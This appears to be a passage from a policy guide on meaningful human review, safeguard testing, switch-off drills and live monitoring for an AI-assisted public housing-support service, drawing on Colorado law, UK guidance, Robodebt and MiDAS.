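Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the new law, but the October draft of the rules kept the January date.

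The law covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. After an adverse decision, a person can correct inaccurate data and get "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and have enough information to understand the output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's result.

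The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would presume that review is reasonable if the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, which includes housing. An organisation could rebut that presumption by showing that review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The last ground is awkward because an organisation can hardly know whether new evidence would change the outcome without looking at it.

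Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. The law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It is less clear whether it covers a public office that runs its own model, because public benefits are on the list of covered subjects but the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado".

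### When a person's involvement is enough

If a caseworker signs a refusal that the model drafted, the tenant's rights may depend on what the caseworker did before signing. In the UK, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what the person should do and be able to do:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
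- influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, through suitable training
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

A person has to be meaningfully involved in every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because the decisions nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data is not enough either. In the guidance's example, a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in records and then decides to issue a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved.

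Many organisations probably fall short of this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In the EU and the UK, a decision with meaningful human involvement generally falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so the person affected does not have the special right to contest it. This gives an office a reason to describe a weak human check as a strong one. Colorado avoids this by basing the right to a review on whether the AI's output affected the outcome, so a human signature alone does not remove that right.

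It is hard to prove that an AI output influenced a decision. Colorado's October draft rules would presume influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, because a good model and a good caseworker should usually agree. But the draft rules let an organisation rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, such as a decision the caseworker recorded before opening the model's output.

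### How rarely people appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. These plans require advance approval, called prior authorization, for some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

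This means that about 470,000 denials led to an appeal and about 380,000 of those appeals succeeded. More than 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

These figures include decisions that were not automated. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures do not separate those from the rest. A reversal also does not prove that the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, because the appeal may have included documents missing from the first request.

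People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, or a doctor who is willing to do the paperwork. If every unchallenged denial was correct, about 9% of insurers' denials were wrong. If the unchallenged denials were wrong as often as the challenged ones, the figure would be 81%, and the data cannot narrow this range.

Comparisons between insurers also leave unclear whether appeals often succeed because people appeal only their strongest cases. Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%, so a low appeal rate doesn't always mean that only the strongest cases are appealed. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of the time, so an 80% reversal rate is not inevitable.

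The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes about removed posts and suspended accounts to independent bodies. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The three platforms make many millions of such decisions in six months, a large share of them automatically, so very few reach these bodies. The 52% may also overstate how often the platforms were wrong, because at least one of the bodies finds for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed content.

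#### What appeals miss

An appeal is much more valuable for revealing errors in other cases than for correcting the one under appeal. Suppose a fault leads the housing-support office to wrongly refuse 1,000 tenants. If 11.5% of them contest the refusal, 115 cases reach a reviewer. With the usual 3% error rate, reviewers correct about 112, and the other 888 tenants get nothing. If one reviewer traces the mistake to five-week payslips and staff search for the other affected tenants, nearly all of the 1,000 can get their money.

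The people who most need to appeal a decision may be the least likely to do so. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that people in precarious financial situations and those with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. It also warns that automated errors can quickly affect large numbers of people. A tenant may also move out before the review ends, and almost nobody contests a mistake in their own favour.

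### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. It needed only a simple rule, not machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had one figure for a whole period of employment, often a year. Software spread this figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

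The rule fails for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. That is $26,000 for the year, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software would count $13,000 as unreported income from the student's time on benefits.

The department then wrote to the person, asking them to confirm or correct the figures. Staff had previously done more of this work, including asking employers for records. Now people had to find payslips that were often several years old. If someone did not reply or could not produce the evidence, the department used the average to calculate a debt. Some people never saw the letter because it went to an old address.

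In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about 20% of those who received the initial letters turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the difference. That figure understates the problem because it leaves out people who paid or gave up. The deeper fault was legal, and the government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that average income was not a sufficient basis for her debt. In 2021, a judge approving a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

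Appeals had exposed the fault long before. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were normally published. The ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging in other cases for more than two and a half years.

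Crenshaw also asks Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed "if-then" rules, because they exercise no discretion. The ICO's draft similarly says that a system does not make its own decision when it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An exemption makes sense for payment cards, but one that covered every fixed rule could also cover a scheme like Robodebt, in which a person chose the rule and software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people whom it did not fit.

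### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it launched in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records and treated differences as possible fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so a person who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming.

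The system sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information, and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If no reply arrived, the software could make a finding of fraud without human review. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a $1,000 discrepancy became a $5,000 debt before interest.

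After lawsuits and a federal inquiry, the agency re-examined its fraud findings. *IEEE Spectrum* reported the results in 2018:

| How MiDAS handled the case | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases. Staff involvement may partly explain the lower error rate in the second row, but the agency did not choose cases for human attention at random, so the difference does not measure how many errors people caught. Even with some human involvement, the error rate was nearly one in two.

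People accused of fraud had 30 days to appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the state of Michigan took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline had passed. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

The housing-support office can learn from this by starting the time limit when it has evidence that a letter arrived, and by never treating silence as an admission. If a tenant doesn't reply, a caseworker should try to phone her before the office takes any money.

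### Whether reviewers correct machines

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green's survey of 41 policies, concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. This challenges the assumption, common among lawmakers, that reviews catch a model's mistakes. Worse, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and then blame frontline staff for its mistakes. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public scrutiny.

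In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers planted the errors, so these rates don't measure how often mistakes happen in practice, but they show how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead even an expert.

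Training people to use AI does not remove the risk that its wrong advice will mislead them. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI received a language model's advice on six written cases. One group received sound advice throughout and scored 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning. The other received deliberately wrong advice in three of the six cases and scored 73%. The trial was small and did not involve treating patients, but the result matters because training is the safeguard that organisations most often propose.

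Some evidence, however, suggests that people can catch an automated system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline see a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. These staff had heard the call and could look at other records, so they had independent grounds for doubting the score.

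This probably explains much of the difference. A reviewer can correct a model if they have information the model lacked, know how to use it, and look at it properly. A reviewer who has only the model's output and a minute to review it can do little more than agree. Green's critique is therefore a convincing argument against assuming that oversight works, but it does not show that all review is useless. The successful Robodebt appeals show that a person who looks at the evidence can find a fault that the organisation's own checks missed.

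#### Judging before seeing the model's answer

An office can help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by having them make their own decision before they see its suggestion. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept AI advice. In their study of 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an office that chooses software by staff satisfaction may end up with a less effective design.

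Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also has a drawback, because people can become attached to their own first answer, just as they can to a machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays and had some of them record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

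The extra time is justified for a contested decision. The model's output already informed the original decision, and the tenant is asking for a judgement that does not start from it. If the reviewer's result differs from the original, a third caseworker can look at both, which deals with the risk of stubbornness. Contested cases are also few enough that the office can spare the extra minutes, provided it has allowed for them in its staffing.

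For ordinary draft refusals, the office could use a lighter version. Before the screen shows the draft, the caseworker would have to enter the first and last dates on the payslip and the total pay, and ordinary software would work out the monthly income. Ana Ruiz would have entered dates covering five weeks, and the software would have shown $2,210 beside the model's $2,550 before the refusal reached the tenant.

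## Testing the safeguards and watching them in use

The housing-support office now has a payslip screen, an output check, a circuit breaker and a phone line, but no evidence yet that they work together. Scores for a model's answers, like those GDS published for GOV.UK Chat, do not show whether a fallback starts or whether a tenant can reach a caseworker. The UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) therefore asks teams, in *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), to evaluate the model and test the whole system around it.

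### Tests before launch

The scope already sets pass marks for in-scope requests, out-of-scope requests and eviction messages. The office also needs to test harmless messages that resemble forbidden ones, because a check may be reacting to single words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which is about failing an exam. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of such prompts, including figurative language, definitions and violent verbs with harmless targets. A tenant might write "these late fees are killing me" or "can I shoot you a photo of my payslip?" Caseworkers should write some of the test messages because they know how tenants talk.

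Next, the team deliberately breaks parts of the service, a practice called fault injection. Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026).

| What the team breaks | How | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops answering | Point the software at an address that always fails | The breaker opens within two minutes, and every message keeps its original date |
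| The model becomes slow | Add a 60-second pause before each reply | Each call stops at 12 seconds, and the tenant gets a fallback |
| The model sends nonsense | Feed in saved empty and garbled replies | The breaker counts them as failures, and no tenant sees them |
| The rent data is old | Swap in last month's copy | The software notices the date and holds payments |
| A payment goes through but the confirmation is lost | Delete the confirmation | The retry does not pay twice |
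| The payment check crashes | Stop it | No money leaves |
| The detector for urgent messages crashes | Stop it | The word list takes over, and eviction messages still reach a person |

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects errors, delays, lost replies and altered data into the tools that models use, and concludes that using a larger model does not make an agent more tolerant of such faults. The paper draws its mix of faults from public reports, which cover some failures better than others, so it recommends using the method to stress-test agents rather than to certify them. The office's table has a similar limit, because it contains only faults that somebody thought of.

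The software should label every deliberate fault as a test in its logs. Otherwise, staff may later count it as a real outage. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds such a label when it delays a model's reply.

The office also has to watch people try to reach the non-automated route. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for UK government testers, recommends auditing every screen against WCAG 2.2 AA, a web accessibility standard. An audit can reveal a button that a screen reader skips, but not whether a worried tenant will notice the phone number. The office should recruit tenants who use a screen reader, are deaf, have a stammer or an accent that phone software misrecognises, or own no smartphone, and give each of them only a decision letter and an invented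 problem. Each test should continue after someone answers the phone, until a caseworker has recorded a decision.

Five people from each group would have an 87% chance of revealing a problem that affects one in three people in that group, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that affects one in ten. If the first five reveal no problems, there is still reason to ask more people.

### How many tests are enough

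The reasoning behind the 300 eviction messages applies to any safeguard. If a safeguard fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so no failures in 300 tests supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

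| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The office has to choose the number of test messages before testing starts. If it keeps adding messages until the result looks good, the confidence figure is no longer valid.

When a pass mark allows some failures, passing the test supports a lower success rate than the pass mark itself. The office requires 388 of 400 in-scope messages to get an answer or a hand-off, a pass mark of 97%. But 12 failures in 400 only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. To support a claim of 3%, the office could allow no more than six failures.

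The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the office writes 30 eviction messages and makes ten versions of each. If the model misreads one version, it will probably misread others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per message and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At ρ = 0.1, the 300 tests count as about 158 independent tests, which supports a failure rate below about 2%. At ρ = 0.5, they count as only about 55, which supports a rate below about 5%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation. It is simpler to write 300 different messages and count a message as failed if any version of it fails.

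Each message is worth testing more than once because models can treat identical text differently, although the repeats do not count as independent tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the majority result of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Three runs raised this to 95%. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), most failures came from a small number of prompts, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three runs. A message that fails one time in ten will still pass all three runs 73% of the time. The office could run every message three times and the eviction messages 20 to 50 times, the range in which failure estimates became stable in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

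The office learns only about cases like those it tests, however many tests it runs. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. If all 300 eviction messages are typed in English, finding no failures is no evidence that the safeguards work for a tenant who dictates in Spanish.

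Few offices could collect the 2,995 different eviction messages needed to rule out a 0.1% miss rate. If even one failure in a thousand is too many, a limit that ordinary software enforces is better evidence than a larger test.

### Switching the model off on purpose

A switch-off drill removes the model from the live service for a set period. Fallbacks that nobody uses tend to fail when they are needed, and fault tests on a copy of the service may miss an expired password or a changed phone number.

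The office should start with a 15-minute drill in a quiet hour. Beforehand, staff write down what they expect to happen, who can end the drill, and when that person must end it, for example if an urgent case has waited 15 minutes. At the normal rate, 135 messages arrive during the drill. If they all wait for the model, it takes about 23 minutes to clear them afterwards. Staff record how long the switch took, whether every urgent message reached a person, how many tenants gave up, and whether anyone was paid twice. They assign each fault an owner and a due date, and repeat the part of the drill that failed. Later drills last an hour, then take place at a busy time, then exclude the engineer who knows the system best.

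Google's yearly disaster drills are a good argument for testing safeguards in practice. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Communications of the ACM, 2012) describes how Google broke live systems and barred key experts from helping. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people did so the next time, and Google discovered that the line held only 40. In another drill, a data centre needed diesel for its generators and nobody could find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card. Reading the plans would not have revealed these problems. But the drills also caused accidental outages and lost revenue, so each one needed a plan for reversing it.

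Hospitals have published more formal exercises. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Ulm University Hospital in Germany, which compressed a simulated 72-hour computer failure into three hours in May 2022. Eight months earlier, only one of 60 units had a written plan for such a failure; by the end, nearly nine in ten had one. Participants still rated preparedness at 34 out of 100. The hospital expected departments to manage a quarter to a third of their normal work without computers. The blood bank coped best, and it still worked mostly on paper.

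The researchers concluded that the months of preparation did more good than the exercise itself. That may be true, but having a date for the exercise probably helped to get the plans written, and counting plans does not show that staff can follow them.

Exercises can also be too easy. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, had 60 staff at a South Korean hospital take seven simulated patients through a virtual outage. The staff completed all seven cases, and the exercise exposed problems with user permissions and the classification of prescriptions. But the hospital normally has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so an exercise with seven patients could not establish whether its backup would cope with the usual volume.

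A planned shutdown of real systems is better evidence, provided it happens when people are working. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports on a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its main system for about 90 minutes from 2 am. Prescriptions on the backup system took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete, but there were only 22.

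### What to measure in live use

After launch, the office can follow the service with seven measures.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Misses | Harmful outputs in a random sample of passed outputs ÷ outputs in the sample |
| False blocks | Good requests or answers blocked ÷ all good requests or answers |
| Time to reach a person | Time from asking for a person to speaking to one who can decide (median, 95th percentile and maximum) |
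| Share who give up | People who leave without a result and do not return within seven days ÷ all who started |
| Outcomes by route | Decisions that a second caseworker would change ÷ decisions rechecked, for each route |
| Decisions overturned | Decisions changed on review ÷ decisions reviewed |
| Time to switch over | Time from the first failed request to the first one the fallback completes |

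Misses are hard to measure when a check works well, because they are rare. In the earlier example, a check passed 9,608 outputs, of which 5 were harmful. A random sample of 200 a week would contain one of them about every ten weeks on average. The office can find more by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, but it then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of passed outputs. Suppose a tenth of passed outputs are close to the hand-off threshold, and staff find 4 misses in a sample of 100 of those and 1 in a sample of 100 of the rest. The estimated overall miss rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 2.5%.

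To measure false blocks, staff have to sample the outputs the check stopped. The office should publish both the false-block rate and the share of stopped outputs that were good, because the two can differ widely. For this check, the false-block rate was 3%, while 76% of the stopped outputs were good.

Interpreting the overturned share also requires the share of refusals that people contest and the result of rechecking a random sample of uncontested refusals. Boban also suggests counting how often staff override the model. A high rate may mean that the model is poor or that staff distrust it, but a rate near zero may mean that nobody is reading the drafts.

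Boban's "mean time to shutdown" runs from when someone starts the shutdown until the system is fully off, so it leaves out the time before anyone notices the fault. An office that took 55 minutes to notice a fault and ten seconds to shut the system down would report ten seconds. The measure should therefore start with the first failure.

#### How an accurate waiting time can mislead

The reported wait time for a phone line can depend heavily on how it is defined. In June 2025, the US Social Security Administration's "average speed of answer" was 13.3 minutes, but callers who chose to hold for a person waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

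Both figures were correct. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, explains that the agency counted anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In fiscal year 2025, 23.8 million callers got a callback, after an average of 109 minutes, and 9.3 million stayed on hold. The audit's figures imply that people who reached an employee waited about an hour and a half on average, compared with the agency's figure of 15 minutes. Waiting for a callback is less tiring than holding, but it is still a burden, especially for someone who can't answer the phone at work.

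The average waiting time also left out calls that never reached an employee. There were about 25 million of these, compared with 33 million that got through, so more than four in ten attempts to reach a person failed. Some were callbacks that staff had not made by the end of the day, which the agency cancelled rather than carrying over. The agency had no median waiting time, and it repeatedly changed which figures it published.

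Service did improve during the year, and the holding time fell to 19 minutes by September. According to the audit, the improvement came from a new phone system and the reassignment of about 1,000 staff. The agency could have shown it just as well with figures that included everyone.

#### Why containment rewards trapping people

Suppose 1,000 tenants use the chat. It solves the problem for 700 and passes 200 to caseworkers, and the other 100 give up. Containment, the share of tenants who never reach a person, is 80%. The office then hides the link to a caseworker. The chat still solves 700 problems, but only 50 tenants reach a person and 250 give up. Containment rises to 95%, even though 150 more tenants leave without help.

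Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* compares this to an older target, average call length, which encouraged staff to rush callers off the phone. Social Security's totals have a related weakness. The agency counted 35 million calls handled by automation as "served", but opened its post-call survey only to people who had spoken to an employee. Its 87% rate for solving problems at first contact therefore does not cover those 35 million calls.

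The office should measure the share of tenants who get a result, whether from software or a person. It can check this by phoning 50 randomly chosen tenants one week later, including some who never reached a caseworker.

### When to narrow the scope or switch the component off

The office should set its triggers for intervening before launch, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad figure. When a trigger is met, the office can often narrow the AI component's scope and keep the rest of the service running.

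| What staff find | What happens at once | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment to the wrong account, or one tenant's data shown to another | The component goes off | Anyone on duty |
| One missed eviction message | The word list runs alongside the detector, and staff search the past week's messages | Duty caseworker |
| Three harmful answers with the same cause | That task leaves the scope | Policy officer |
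| Five or more errors in the weekly sample of 200 | The model may explain rules but not decide payments | Head of casework |
| A change of model without notice | Automatic decisions stop until the tests pass | Duty engineer |

The trigger of five errors in a weekly sample is based on a normal error rate of 0.5%, or an average of one error a week. At that rate, five or more errors would occur in the same week by chance about once in five years. If the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would reach the trigger in 97% of weeks.

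Anyone in the last column may stop the component alone and without proof. A mistaken half-hour stop delays 270 messages, which the model then clears in 45 minutes. Switching the component back on should require a signature from the head of casework and a repeat of the failed test.

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for UK public bodies, also requires a named person who can pause or disable the AI, and lists conditions for a pause. For high-risk uses such as benefits triage, the conditions include accuracy below 92% and a gap of more than 5 percentage points between protected groups. Fixed limits are useful because a manager cannot dispute them, but these are too loose to serve as targets, since at 92% accuracy the office would send out about 43 wrong results an hour.

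Checking the limit on the accuracy gap between groups also requires a larger sample than many teams will take. With 100 cases from each of two groups at 92% accuracy, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 7.5 points. The office would need around 230 cases per group to reduce that to 5 points.

### What to retest after a change

Two large failures in November 2026 followed routine changes. According to Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, Microsoft's office services went down for about a day, and the US aviation regulator stopped all departures for more than four hours the next day. Nobody has linked either failure to AI, but the existing safeguards missed the problem in both cases.

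CDDO bans silent updates, and if a supplier changes the model, the service should normally pause until the team has retested it. This is sensible for decisions, but the office will want to avoid having to pause whenever the supplier chooses to make a change, so its contract should fix the model version and require notice of changes. The office can also send the same 50 messages every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's, which may reveal an unannounced change.

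| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Scope, harmless lookalikes, output check |
| Model or supplier | Everything, including the hand-off threshold and the fault tests |
| Rent rules or guidance pages | Answers that cite them, stored answers, the fixed-rules form |
| A guardrail or its threshold | Misses, false blocks and the number of cases sent to staff |
| Phone menu, login or letters | Access tests with tenants |

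CDDO suggests that a high-risk service send a new version of its model 5% of the traffic, then 25%, then all of it. The office should not expect its tests to prove that the new version is better. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,700 prompts for each version. Testing both versions on the same messages can reduce this number, but with a few hundred messages the office can realistically aim only to show that the new version still meets the pass marks.

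### A checklist for an outside assessor

CDDO scores evidence from 1 to 4. A statement such as "We have tested this" scores 1. To score 4, a team has to show what the tests found, which control addresses those findings, who owns that control and how the team will revise it.

The assessor should ask for counts as well as percentages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not establish that nothing failed unless the denominator and the rounding are known. Two failures in 1,000 round to 0% at the nearest whole percent. The assessor should also ask what was counted, because AI companies' reports sometimes count repeated attempts at one task and sometimes count tasks with up to 30 attempts each.

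The assessor, not the office, should choose the cases to examine.

| Item | Evidence to request | What the assessor can try |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The dated list of tasks, inputs, people, actions and exclusions, with two caseworkers' labels for the test messages | Send ten borderline messages |
| Limits on actions | Permission settings and payment caps | On a test account, try to get a $301 payment and a closed claim |
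| Guardrails | Counts of misses and false blocks, with sample sizes | Send ten harmless messages that look forbidden |
| Hand-offs | The threshold calculation, and error rates by confidence and language | Recheck 20 outputs that no person reviewed |
| Fallbacks | Logs of the last two drills, what broke and when staff fixed it | Watch a 15-minute switch-off |
| Notices | Letters from every route, and results from readers who explained them back | Compare ten letters with the case files |
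| Non-automated route | Waiting times that include callbacks and people who gave up | Phone as a tenant with no smartphone |
| Staffing | Arrivals by hour, the surge plan and errors on practice claims | Ask a caseworker to decide a claim without the model |
| Review | Results for contested refusals and for a sample of uncontested ones | Follow one overturned decision until the money arrives |
| Live measures | Formulas, raw counts and every change of definition in the past year | Recalculate one published figure |
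| Switch-off | The names of those who can do it on each shift, and a log of each use | Ask whoever is on duty to show how |
| Changes | A list of changes with the tests that followed each one | Pick one change and find its results |
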